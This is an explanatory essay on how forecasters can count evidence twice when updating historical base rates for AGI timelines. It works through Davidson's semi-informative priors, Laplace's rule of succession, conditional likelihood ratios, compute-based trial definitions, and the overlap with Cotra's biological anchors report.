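# Counting the same evidence twice when updating a historical prior about AI

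## Base rates, trials and likelihood ratios

Double counting means adjusting a probability for a fact that it already reflects, so that the fact moves the forecast twice. The error is easy to make in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them have two stages. The forecaster first takes a starting number from history, such as how often scientific fields reach their most ambitious goals, and then raises or lowers it for what seems particular to AI: the growth in computing power, the decades of failed attempts, the opinions of experts, and the speed of recent progress. Whether these adjustments double count evidence depends on what went into the starting number.

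Many of these forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

The starting number usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For example, the research project AI Impacts examined how long notable mathematical conjectures had stayed open, and found that an unsolved one had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Someone who thinks that building AGI resembles proving a theorem could start from 1 in 170 a year. Davidson cites the figure but doubts the resemblance. People who disagree about a base rate usually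 accept the count but dispute the class, because any project belongs to many classes.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Both terms are relative to that piece of evidence, so the posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next.

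Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior, and it is simplest in odds. Odds of 1:4 on a hypothesis mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 1/5. In the form that appears in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, the calculation is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. The population has one sick person for every four healthy ones, so a patient's prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability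 of 3/7 or about 43%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or 1/7, which lowers the odds to 1:28 and the probability to about 3%.

The rule has a condition that matters a good deal for forecasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the underlying principle, which is that a person updates on new evidence, and on all of it. Multiplying by 3 is legitimate in the medical case because the 1:4 describes people who haven't been tested yet.

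### Laplace's rule of succession

The patient comes from a population with known numbers of sick and healthy people, but there is no such population for AGI. Nobody had built AGI by 2020, so dividing successes by attempts would give the next attempt a zero probability of success, however few attempts there had been.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for data this thin. According to Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, it is the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of inference after Bayes's own. If all n observed instances of something have had a certain property, the probability that the next one will have it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and expressed the result as a bet. Laplace dated the beginning of history to five thousand years before his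 time, which gives about 1.8 million sunrises without an exception and odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown probability p of success and that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. From these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that the next trial succeeds after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, mention a common interpretation of the formula, that it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. Forecasters call these virtual observations.

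To apply the rule to AGI, Davidson first treats each calendar year as a trial and starts counting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference from which most accounts date the field. By 2020 there had been 64 trials and 64 failures. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/66, about 1.5%. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, a date that Davidson chose to allow comparison with an earlier forecast from the same funder, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

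65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of 16 more failures is about 80%, which leaves 16/81, or 20%, for AGI by 2036. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor too far, to 81/82, but the rounded answer is the same.)

Davidson thinks the 20% is too high, because the uniform starting assumption implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research projects take would have put both figures far lower, and some of that initial overoptimism remains in the estimate even after 64 failures.

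Another defect is that the answer can depend on how finely one divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Her colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and finds 11/21, about 52%. They used the same data and the same rule but unknowingly started from different priors. Before looking at any record, she gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and he gave it 1/11. To fix this, Sevilla and Erdil set the chance that an event that has not happened in T years will not happen in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T). With T = 64 and t = 16 that is 0.8, which gives the same 20% for AGI as before, so the division of time into trials is not what makes the figure too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is too aggressive wherever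 prior knowledge points to a long wait and the record is still short.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and makes four of its hidden choices explicit.

The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which is 1/2 in Laplace's rule. The start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time, is when the count of trials begins, because earlier failures are weak evidence about the chances of success after it. The trial definition is the unit of effort that counts as one chance of success. The simplest choice is a calendar year, but Davidson also uses 1% increases in total researcher-years and in compute, the amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The number of virtual successes determines how much each failure lowers the estimate.

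Suppose that the forecaster begins with α virtual successes and β virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of successes among them, α/(α + β). Each real failure adds one to the total, and after n of them the estimate is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives the form that Davidson prefers:

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

E(p) is the probability that the next trial succeeds, and γ is one over the first-trial probability. This form usefully separates two grounds for doubt. The term γ reflects how hard the task looked before anyone tried it, and n/α reflects how much doubt the failures have added. Setting γ = 2 and α = 1 gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

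The number of virtual successes, α, determines how much failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 50 failures the estimate falls to 1/600 with α = 0.1, 1/150 with α = 1, and 1/105 with α = 10. Davidson considers the fall to 1/600 too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising when each trial had a 1% chance of success, and the fall to 1/105 too small. He prefers values of α between 0.5 and 1 and uses 1 for most of his report.

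The first-trial probability is where reference classes come in. Davidson uses four, with a calendar year as the trial.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technological developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
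| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the class at the top of the table, Davidson lists 11 achievements of science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, Davidson tries to correct for this with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which amounts to a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort. Davidson's final range is 1/1000 to 1/100, centred on 1/300, and Davidson describes all the arguments behind it as fairly weak. Davidson weighs the four classes by judgement rather than with a formula.

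### The central calendar-year case

With γ = 300, α = 1 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in the year after 2020 is 1/364, a little under 0.3%. The chances of failure over 16 years cancel as they did for Laplace:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of at least one success is what remains:

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%

The denominator is the sum of 299 virtual failures, 64 real ones and the 16 trials still to come. More generally, with one virtual success, γ − 1 virtual failures and n real failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(γ − 1 + n + m). Readers can use this formula to check any of Davidson's calendar-year figures. With the same 64 real failures and 16 future trials, γ = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81.

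Changing the first-trial probability affects the result more than changing any other single input here, and it is also the input with the least data behind it. Raising it from 1/300 to 1/100 raises the result to 8.9%, and lowering it to 1/1000 lowers the result to 1.5%. Using half a virtual success gives 3.6%. Moving the start date to 2000 gives only 4.8%, even though it removes 44 of the 64 failures. Davidson's overall estimate of AGI by 2036 was higher, about 8%, because it averages over several rules with different trial definitions. Other inputs that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

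All of these figures come from a March 2021 forecast. Davidson asks what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only the yearly inputs to AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. He deliberately excludes what AI systems could do, even in 2020, and researchers' views on when AGI will arrive. The funder has since added a note at the top of the report that some of the content may be outdated. The 4.2% is a useful worked example because all of its inputs are visible, but it is not a current estimate.

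Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because he means it as a starting point for people who will add other evidence. In a footnote he grants that "technically speaking the distribution is also a posterior", because it takes into account the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020. In 1956, before any failures, the formula with the same inputs would have given a 16/315, or 5.1%, chance of AGI in the next 16 years. The 64 failures account for the entire drop from 5.1% to 4.2%. The 4.2% can therefore be used as a prior when updating on a discovery made in 2021, but it already includes the evidence from 1956 to 2020.

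Nobody can tell from an estimate alone whether it already accounts for past failures. Davidson compares an observer who starts with γ = 10 and sees ten failures with another who starts with γ = 20 and has seen none. With one virtual success each, both give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and both will update identically on any later failure. Likewise, an estimate of 1/364 for next year could come from someone who started at 1/300 and updated on 64 failures, or from someone who started at 1/364 and has not yet updated on any.

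Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear visual guide to the framework, mixes up the stages by giving Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is roughly the output for the 16 years to 2036, and the first-trial probability he started with was 1/300. Anyone who put 4% back into the formula as the first-trial probability and then updated on the same 64 failures would get 16/(24 + 64 + 16), or about 15%.

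## What it means to count evidence twice

Davidson's 1/364 already reflects the 64 failures, so updating it on them again would be an easy double count to recognise. Many cases are less clear because the new evidence only partly overlaps with the old. Defining the error to cover both kinds of case requires another rule of probability.

### The conditional likelihood ratio

The chain rule gives the probability that two things are both true. One multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. For two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, and a hypothesis H, it reads as follows, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

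P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H, E1)

The same holds if H is false. Dividing one equation by the other gives the correct update on both pieces of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E1 | H)/P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | H, E1)/P(E2 | not-H, E1)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of E2 given E1. Double counting replaces it with P(E2 | H)/P(E2 | not-H), the ratio E2 would have if we didn't know E1.

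Suppose one bridge in ten opens on schedule. The *Herald* predicts an on-schedule opening for 80% of the bridges that open on schedule and 20% of those that don't, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. When the *Herald* makes this prediction about a particular bridge, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The *Gazette*, which has the same record, then makes the same prediction. How much this changes the odds depends on where the *Gazette* got its story.

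If the *Gazette* reprints everything in the *Herald*, it would have made the same prediction whether or not the bridge was going to be late, so the conditional ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. If the two papers' mistakes are unrelated, the ratio is 4 again, which makes the odds 16:9 and the probability 64%. In an intermediate case, the papers share some of their sources. Suppose that once the *Herald* has predicted an opening on schedule, the *Gazette* agrees for 90% of the bridges that open on time and 60% of those that don't. The conditional ratio is then 1.5, the odds are 6:9, and the probability is 40%.

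Counting bridges gives the same 40%. Of 1,000 bridges, 100 open on schedule and 900 open late. Both papers predict success for 72 of the 100 and for 108 of the 900, and 72 out of 180 is 40%. Someone who multiplies by 4 twice assumes that both papers are wrong about only 36 of the late bridges. The resulting 64% is right for unrelated papers but not for papers with common sources.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, describe the extreme case, in which someone treats one piece of evidence as two independent pieces and so squares its likelihood ratio. They imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair, and announces that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most plausible murderer. The detective's confidence is already a posterior that takes the earring into account, so citing the earring again as a reason to be more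 confident would be a mistake.

### How large the error is, and in which direction

A full double count multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio once too often, so the error grows with the strength of the evidence. With partial overlap, the odds are too high or too low by the full ratio divided by the conditional one, which for the newspapers is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. Starting from 10%, the effect of using the same evidence a second time is:

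| Likelihood ratio | Probability after one use | Probability after two uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.24 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 31% | 64% |
| 10 | 53% | 92% |

The 1.24 comes from a CIA exercise of the 1970s on the risk of war in the Middle East. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning an attack on Syria at 10%. The Israeli finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, which raises the 10% to 12%. Using the remark again would add less than three percentage points. But the analysts carried their probabilities forward from one report to the next, so small errors could accumulate. Using ten remarks of this strength twice each would make the odds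 more than eight times too high.

Counting evidence against a hypothesis twice makes the forecast too low. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, illustrate this with a murder case in which the suspect is guilty. A fingerprint examiner narrowly favours the conclusion that the prints on the weapon are the suspect's. The examiner then hears that a DNA test found no match, defers to the more reliable method, and also reports no match. The court now has two results in the suspect's favour and acquits, although the fingerprint result partly repeats the DNA result.

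### Overlap without repetition

In the newspaper and fingerprint cases, information passed from one source to another. Evidence can also overlap without this. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour. The analyst weighs invasion against no invasion, but "no invasion" covers both severe pressure short of war and no severe pressure at all. Grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts all but rule out the latter. When troops then move towards the border, the analyst finds the movement almost as likely under a campaign of pressure as before an invasion, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

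Suppose, using invented numbers, that troops have a 90% chance of moving before an invasion, 90% during a pressure campaign and 10% otherwise. If the analyst at first considers the two peaceful possibilities equally likely, the movement has a likelihood ratio of 90/50, or 1.8, in favor of invasion. Once the warnings have ruled out the 10% case, the ratio is 90/90, or 1. An analyst who still used 1.8 would be double counting, even though a troop movement and a warning are different events. This is why the definition depends on the conditional likelihood ratio and not on whether two facts are the same.

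Dependence can also make later evidence stronger. If the editor of the *Gazette* enjoys contradicting the *Herald*, agreement between the papers may warrant a ratio above 4, in which case a forecaster who used 4 would give it too little weight.

Calculating a conditional ratio requires knowing what went into the earlier number. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) point out in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* that a fingerprint examiner who takes account of a DNA result may become more accurate but less useful to a court that also hears the DNA result. Kaye (2015) notes in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* that a judge or jury cannot weigh an opinion that mixes scientific and other information without knowing which part is which. Forecasters who adjust a base rate by feel create the same problem. The adjusted rate may well be better than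 the raw frequency, but other people can't tell which further adjustments would repeat something already in it.

### What double counting is not

Picking the wrong reference class is a different mistake from double counting. If the bridge is a footbridge, and half of all footbridges open on schedule, then 10% was a poor prior however carefully the forecaster uses the newspapers. That error exists before any adjustment, whereas double counting happens only during the adjustment.

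An out-of-date prior has the opposite problem of leaving evidence out. The remedy is to add only what has happened since the prior was formed. A forecaster who starts from a 2020 survey of experts should adjust for progress after 2020. Adjusting for all progress since 2012 would recount eight years of news that the experts already had the chance to consider.

Old evidence may also lose its force because the question has changed. Zlotnick cites the Soviet assurances of summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. These assurances became weaker evidence of current Soviet policy as time passed, since governments reconsider their decisions. The hypotheses in Schweitzer's exercise were especially prone to this problem because they concerned the next 30 days, a period that moved forward with each report. An analyst who discounts old evidence for this reason is correcting for its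 age and has not necessarily counted it twice.

Two facts with a common cause may or may not overlap as evidence. Sikorski and Gebharter distinguish two ways forensic results can depend on each other. Results may agree because the same hypothesis, if true, would produce both, or because one examiner used the other's findings. The first kind of agreement is what one hopes for from good evidence, and it doesn't reduce the weight of either result.

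The answer can depend on the hypothesis, however. Suppose the murderer must have been at the scene, and an innocent suspect has a 10% chance of having been there for some other reason. Suppose also that DNA and fingerprint tests each give a match 90% of the time if the suspect was there and 1% of the time if not. If the tests err independently, each match has a likelihood ratio of 90 for the suspect having been at the scene, and both count in full. For guilt, the DNA match has a ratio of about 9, but the fingerprint match has a ratio of only about 1.1 given the DNA match, because an innocent suspect whose DNA matched was very probably at the scene and so would probably have left fingerprints too.

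Growth in compute can raise both the test scores of AI systems and researchers' expectations about AGI. Those expectations are further evidence about AGI only to the extent that researchers know something relevant beyond the scores.

Finally, a modeller can properly use one fact in two parts of a model. Climate scientists often worry about this because they use past temperatures both to set uncertain quantities in a model and to judge the model. Steele and Werndl defend the practice. One of their examples is a study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. The same temperature record favoured the models with both influences and narrowed the plausible range for the effect of aerosols, the small airborne particles that on balance cool the planet.

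This is legitimate because a model's likelihood is an average over its possible settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before the data came in. Suppose a scientist considers two models equally probable. Model A has no adjustable settings and gives the observed result a probability of 50%. Model B has ten equally plausible settings, one of which gives the result a probability of 90% while the other nine rule it out. B's average is 9%, so the result favours A by 50 to 9 and raises A's probability to 85%. The same update also leaves B with only one possible setting. The mistake would be to tune B to the result first and then compare the tuned version with A on that same result. Tuned B gives the result a probability of 90%, so A's probability would fall to 36%.

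Steele and Werndl apply the term "double-counting" to a legitimate practice, using the same data both to set a theory's adjustable quantities and to support the theory. They describe the actual error as updating again on old evidence. The philosopher John Worrall disagrees with them, and his "no-double-counting" rule holds that data used to set those quantities cannot also support the general theory. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2016), Steele and Werndl accept that the rule gives the right result in some special cases. In one, they compare two exact formulas with three unknown quantities each, and treat every possible version of both as equally probable. Three measurements are enough to fix the unknowns in both formulas and don't favour either. A fourth then fits one formula and refutes the other. In most of science, where models allow for random error, the same data can both set the quantities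 and support the theory.

### Hard cases

A forecaster may choose a reference class because recent progress made it seem apt. Suppose there are two candidate classes, one in which 50% of technologies arrived within the period in question and one in which 5% did. Leaving recent progress aside, the forecaster gives them weights of 20% and 80%, which makes the prior 14%. The observed progress is four times as likely for a technology in the faster class, so updating on it makes the weights equal and raises the estimate to 27.5%.

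If recent progress is evidence only about which class fits, the update from 14% to 27.5% is complete. Treated as direct evidence about arrival, the same progress has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which accounts for that entire rise. Applying the ratio again counts the progress twice and gives 47%. A forecaster who uses no explicit weights makes the same mistake by adopting the faster class outright because AI is advancing quickly, then raising the estimate for the same reason. If recent progress also helps predict which technologies within a class arrive early, the overlap is partial and some further adjustment is justified.

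Whether an author has counted evidence twice depends on why they chose the reference class. If they cite recent progress as the reason and later multiply by its full likelihood ratio, the text shows that they counted it twice. If they give no reason, a reader can suspect an overlap but can't demonstrate it. A class chosen before the progress happened can't reflect it, except as a prediction. Steele and Werndl propose avoiding the error by asking what one would have believed without the evidence, though they admit that it isn't clear how to construct such a prior.

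Predictions are a hard case because a prior may already include a forecast that later comes true. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by some date if compute grows quickly and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and considers rapid growth 80% likely. The prior is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. If the rapid growth happens, the forecaster should move to 30%. This isn't double counting, because the prior treated rapid growth as only 80% likely. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, since rapid growth was likely whether or not AGI arrives by the date.

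A forecaster who forgot that the 26% prior already allows for rapid growth would count that growth twice. The odds of AGI are almost four times as high with rapid growth as without it, and multiplying the prior odds by that factor would raise the probability to 58%. If the prior had treated rapid growth as certain, it would already have been 30%, and seeing the growth would not change it. Davidson's projections to 2100 assume a single path in this way, with spending on computation rising to $1 billion by 2036. Spending that follows this path is no reason to raise those estimates, although spending well ahead of it could be.

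The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a limit that helps catch double counting. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A forecaster breaks this limit if they give an outcome a 26% probability, are 80% sure that rapid growth will come, and plan to raise their probability to 58% if it does. An 80% chance of reaching 58% would by itself justify a probability of at least 46% today.

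In another hard case, a forecaster uses a fact to choose a model but not to set its parameters. Someone might notice that the scores of AI systems have risen exponentially, adopt an exponential model for that reason, and then take the growth rate from other data. The chain rule applies again:

P(model and growth rate | record) = P(model | record) × P(growth rate | model, record)

The record belongs in both factors. After using it to help choose the model, the forecaster can still use it to estimate the growth rate, and leaving it out would waste evidence. But the forecaster can't then cite the model's good fit to the record as a further reason to trust the model, because that fit was the reason for choosing it.

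The choice may also have happened before any formal comparison. Steele and Werndl point out that climate scientists have presumably already dismissed many possible models because those models had little prospect of fitting the data. Giving the remaining models equal priors that add up to 1 overstates how plausible they were at the outset. A comparison among them can still be sound if their relative priors don't depend on the data, but the models' priors should add up to less than 1 to allow for the rejected models.

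## Compute growth inside the definition of a trial

Before adjusting a base rate for compute growth, a forecaster should check whether the base rate already includes it. In Davidson's report, that depends on what counts as a trial. The 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 comes from counting each calendar year as one trial, however much money and computing power developers use that year. Davidson also calculates versions of the forecast that define trials by research effort or by compute, and in those a year of rapid growth contains more trials than a year of slow growth.

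| One trial | Central estimate of AGI by 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5% to 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop one AI system so far | 15% | 2% to 25% |

The estimates increase down the table largely because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown quickly. But the 15% figure also depends on estimates of how much computation brains and evolution use, and partly on a later start date. The step from 4% to 15% therefore overstates the effect of compute growth alone on the forecast.

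### From calendar years to researcher-years

A researcher-year is a year of work by one researcher. Davidson counts percentage increases in total researcher-years because his uncertainty about how much research AGI will take spans several orders of magnitude. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success and the field kept growing exponentially, the forecast would concentrate the probability of AGI around a few decades. Even after a thousand years of growing effort without success, the probability for the next year would be as high as ever.

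The percentage version also fits a common economic model of research, in which the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers and the current level of technology. As long as earlier progress doesn't speed up later progress too strongly, the level of technology is proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years. If that power is 2, for example, each 1% rise in researcher-years raises the level of technology by 2.01%, whether the rise happens in 1960 or 2030. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

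He derives the new first-trial probability from the 1/300 he had already chosen for calendar years, though he could have estimated it from the number of researcher-years that other ambitious projects took. He judges that the calendar-year forecast would be reasonable for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the new probability so that a field growing at that rate gets exactly the calendar-year forecast.

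AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson uses 11% a year, from a count of peer-reviewed papers over two decades. At that rate a year brings about 2.5 times as many 1% rises as it would at 4.3%. This makes the result easy to check, because one can keep the calendar-year formula and count each year of AI research as 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 future trials:

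40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%

Davidson's own figure is 7.9%. If growth had multiplied only the future trials, the figure would have been 40/(299 + 64 + 40), or 9.9%, but the same growth also means that researchers had already tried and failed more often by 2020. At 21% a year, the highest rate in Davidson's sources, the forecast is 11%. No constant rate can raise the forecast above 16/80, or 20%, because a higher rate adds trials to the past 64 years as well as the next 16.

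### From researcher-years to compute

Davidson converts from research to compute using X, the number of doublings of compute that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. His central value for X is 5, based on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The analysis found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, in a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled.

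The count starts from one dollar's worth of compute at 1956 prices. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these make about 59 doublings. For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that the price falls another hundredfold. He has two forecasts for the cost of the largest training run by then, a conservative one of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion. They give 11 and 21 further doublings. (The heading of one table in his report misprints the aggressive $100 billion as $100 million.)

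These doublings also convert into typical years. At 4.3% growth, total researcher-years double about every 16.5 years, so with X = 5 one doubling of compute counts for a fifth of that, or 3.3 years. The record up to 2020 then amounts to 193 failures, and the future to 36.5 or 69 trials:

Conservative: 36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5) = 6.9%

Aggressive: 69/(299 + 193 + 69) = 12.3%

Davidson weights the two forecasts equally and gets 9.5%, after rounding the second to 12%. (Elsewhere in his report the same estimate appears as 10% and 11%.)

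The result depends heavily on the exchange rate, X. The two forecasts give 13% and 22% with X = 1, but only 4.4% and 8.1% with X = 10. At X = 10, compute growth on the conservative forecast adds almost nothing to the 4.2% obtained by counting calendar years as trials.

### Where the 15% comes from

Davidson's central estimate for compute trials averages the 9.5% with three estimates from biology. He bases these partly on Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. At that rate, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years and about 10²¹ in two weeks. He also uses an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, that all nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution.

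| Method | Start of the count | AGI by 2036, averaging the two spending forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate between research and compute, X = 5 | 1956 | 9.5% |
| Even chance of AGI by the time a system uses 10²⁴ operations | 1956 | 12% |
| Even chance of AGI by the time a system uses 10⁴¹ operations | When a system first uses 10²¹ | 17% to 18% |
| 80% chance of AGI between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, with each tenfold rise equally likely | When a system first uses 10²¹ | 22% |

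10²¹ is a late starting point because GPT-3 used only about 300 times as much compute. Starting there ignores nearly all the failures since 1956. In orders of magnitude, the conservative case for the third method is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. On the same spending forecast, the second method has a higher first-trial probability but gives only 9%, because it counts every failure since 1956.

Davidson doesn't believe any of the biological hypotheses literally and says that they depart somewhat from the spirit of his project. He includes them because their answers were broadly similar to those from his other method. Comparing 4.2% with 9.5% shows the effect of compute growth on the forecast much more clearly, because both figures use the 1956 start date and the same initial view of how hard AGI would be.

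### Counting the growth a second time

Davidson raises the probability from 4.2% to 9.5% by changing the definition of a trial, without using an explicit likelihood ratio. This raises the odds from about 0.044 to about 0.105, which is the same effect as applying a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

Suppose that a reader adopts the 9.5% as a prior and then decides to raise it because compute is growing fast. If they think this growth deserves a likelihood ratio of 2.4, they get:

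0.105 × 2.4 = 0.252, or a probability of 20%

A reader who did this would count the growth in compute twice and get a forecast about twice as high as it should be. Davidson did not do this. His overall estimate is a weighted average of the trial definitions, which uses the growth once and at partial weight.

The mistake is easier to make with the overall estimate of 8%, because the headline figure alone doesn't show that it includes compute trials. Multiplying its odds by 2.4 gives 17%. A reader convinced that compute drives progress should instead give the compute version more weight, which brings the estimate to at most 9.5% on the cleaner calculation.

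Compute growth can also enter earlier, through the first-trial probability. Davidson tells readers to give calendar years more weight if they allowed for fast-growing inputs when choosing that probability, or took it from fields that grew unusually quickly. He says he tried to avoid doing so himself. A reader might choose 1/100 a year over 1/300 only because computers were improving so fast. With calendar years, this choice already gives a forecast of 8.9%. If the reader then switches to compute trials and keeps the 1/100, the forecast rises to about 15%, compared with 9.5% if they had made the same switch with 1/300.

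### What a reader can still learn from Cotra

Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called "biological anchors", estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody could afford that much. In an appendix to his own report, Davidson recommends that readers who find Cotra's report convincing move their probabilities towards hers, which are slightly higher for the coming decades. How far they should move depends on which version of Davidson's forecast they start from.

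The compute version already relies heavily on Cotra. The fall of 11 orders of magnitude in the price of compute and the further hundredfold fall by 2036 both come from data in Cotra's draft. The $100 billion is the high end of one of Cotra's spending forecasts, and the 10⁴¹ operations for evolution is also Cotra's figure. In Davidson's central estimate of 8%, compute trials start with 30% of the weight, and 25 of those 30 points go to the two versions set to give an even chance at 10²⁴ or 10⁴¹ operations.

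A reader who used calendar years has none of this in their prior, so nearly all of Cotra's argument is new to them. A reader at 9.5% has already counted the forecasts of price and spending, but not the comparison with brains and evolution. A reader at 15% has also counted some of that comparison, so only the rest of Cotra's anchors, the weights on each, and the forecast of how fast algorithms will improve are new to them.

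As an invented example, suppose Cotra's whole argument justifies moving the calendar-year reader from 4.2% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of 4, and that compute growth contributes a factor of 2.4 to that ratio, as it does for Davidson. The reader at 9.5% has already counted compute growth, so the part of the argument that is new to them has a conditional likelihood ratio of 4/2.4, or about 1.7. Updating on that part brings them to 15% too, since both readers have now used the same evidence. If the second reader used the full ratio of 4, they would count compute growth twice and get 30%.

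Davidson's appendix avoids this error. Moving towards another forecast is different from multiplying by a likelihood ratio, and a reader who simply replaced their own number with Cotra's would count nothing twice. A reader would double-count by treating Cotra's report as a second, independent reason to expect AGI soon. The two forecasts share assumptions about prices and spending, so if those assumptions are wrong, both forecasts are wrong.

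Davidson and Cotra both used the ImageNet result, which is a less obvious overlap. Davidson concedes in a footnote that using it is "not strictly allowed", since his project excludes knowledge of how AI research is going, and says that he only anchors lightly on it. In a passage in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Cotra names it as the main source for the forecast of algorithmic progress and says that this part of the model received the least research.

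Both reports use the ImageNet result, but it pushes their forecasts in opposite directions. In Cotra's model, faster algorithmic progress lets each unit of compute achieve more and brings AGI closer. In Davidson's, it raises X, which means that a doubling of compute counts for less relative to a doubling of research, and so lowers the probability of AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices turned out fairly close, but algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra expected. Correcting that figure would have removed most of the error in Cotra's forecast, which had centred on the 2050s. With researcher-years still growing at 11%, the same correction would roughly double X to about 10 and cut Davidson's probability from 9.5% to about 6%. The shared use of the ImageNet result therefore doesn't by itself show which way the overlap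 would bias a combined forecast.

### Only unexpected growth is new evidence

Davidson's treatment of researcher-years suggests how to avoid counting growth twice. He estimates that the calendar-year forecast already implicitly included 4.3% growth in AI research. If research had grown at exactly that rate, the forecast would still be 4.2%. With 3% growth it would fall to 3.2%, and with 11% it would rise to 7.9%. When he instead assumes that the calendar-year forecast included 8.6% growth, 11% growth raises it only to 5.1%. The same 11% growth is therefore equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

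Bayes' rule gives a general version of this. Rearranging the odds form produces:

likelihood ratio of the observed growth = odds of AGI given that growth / prior odds of AGI

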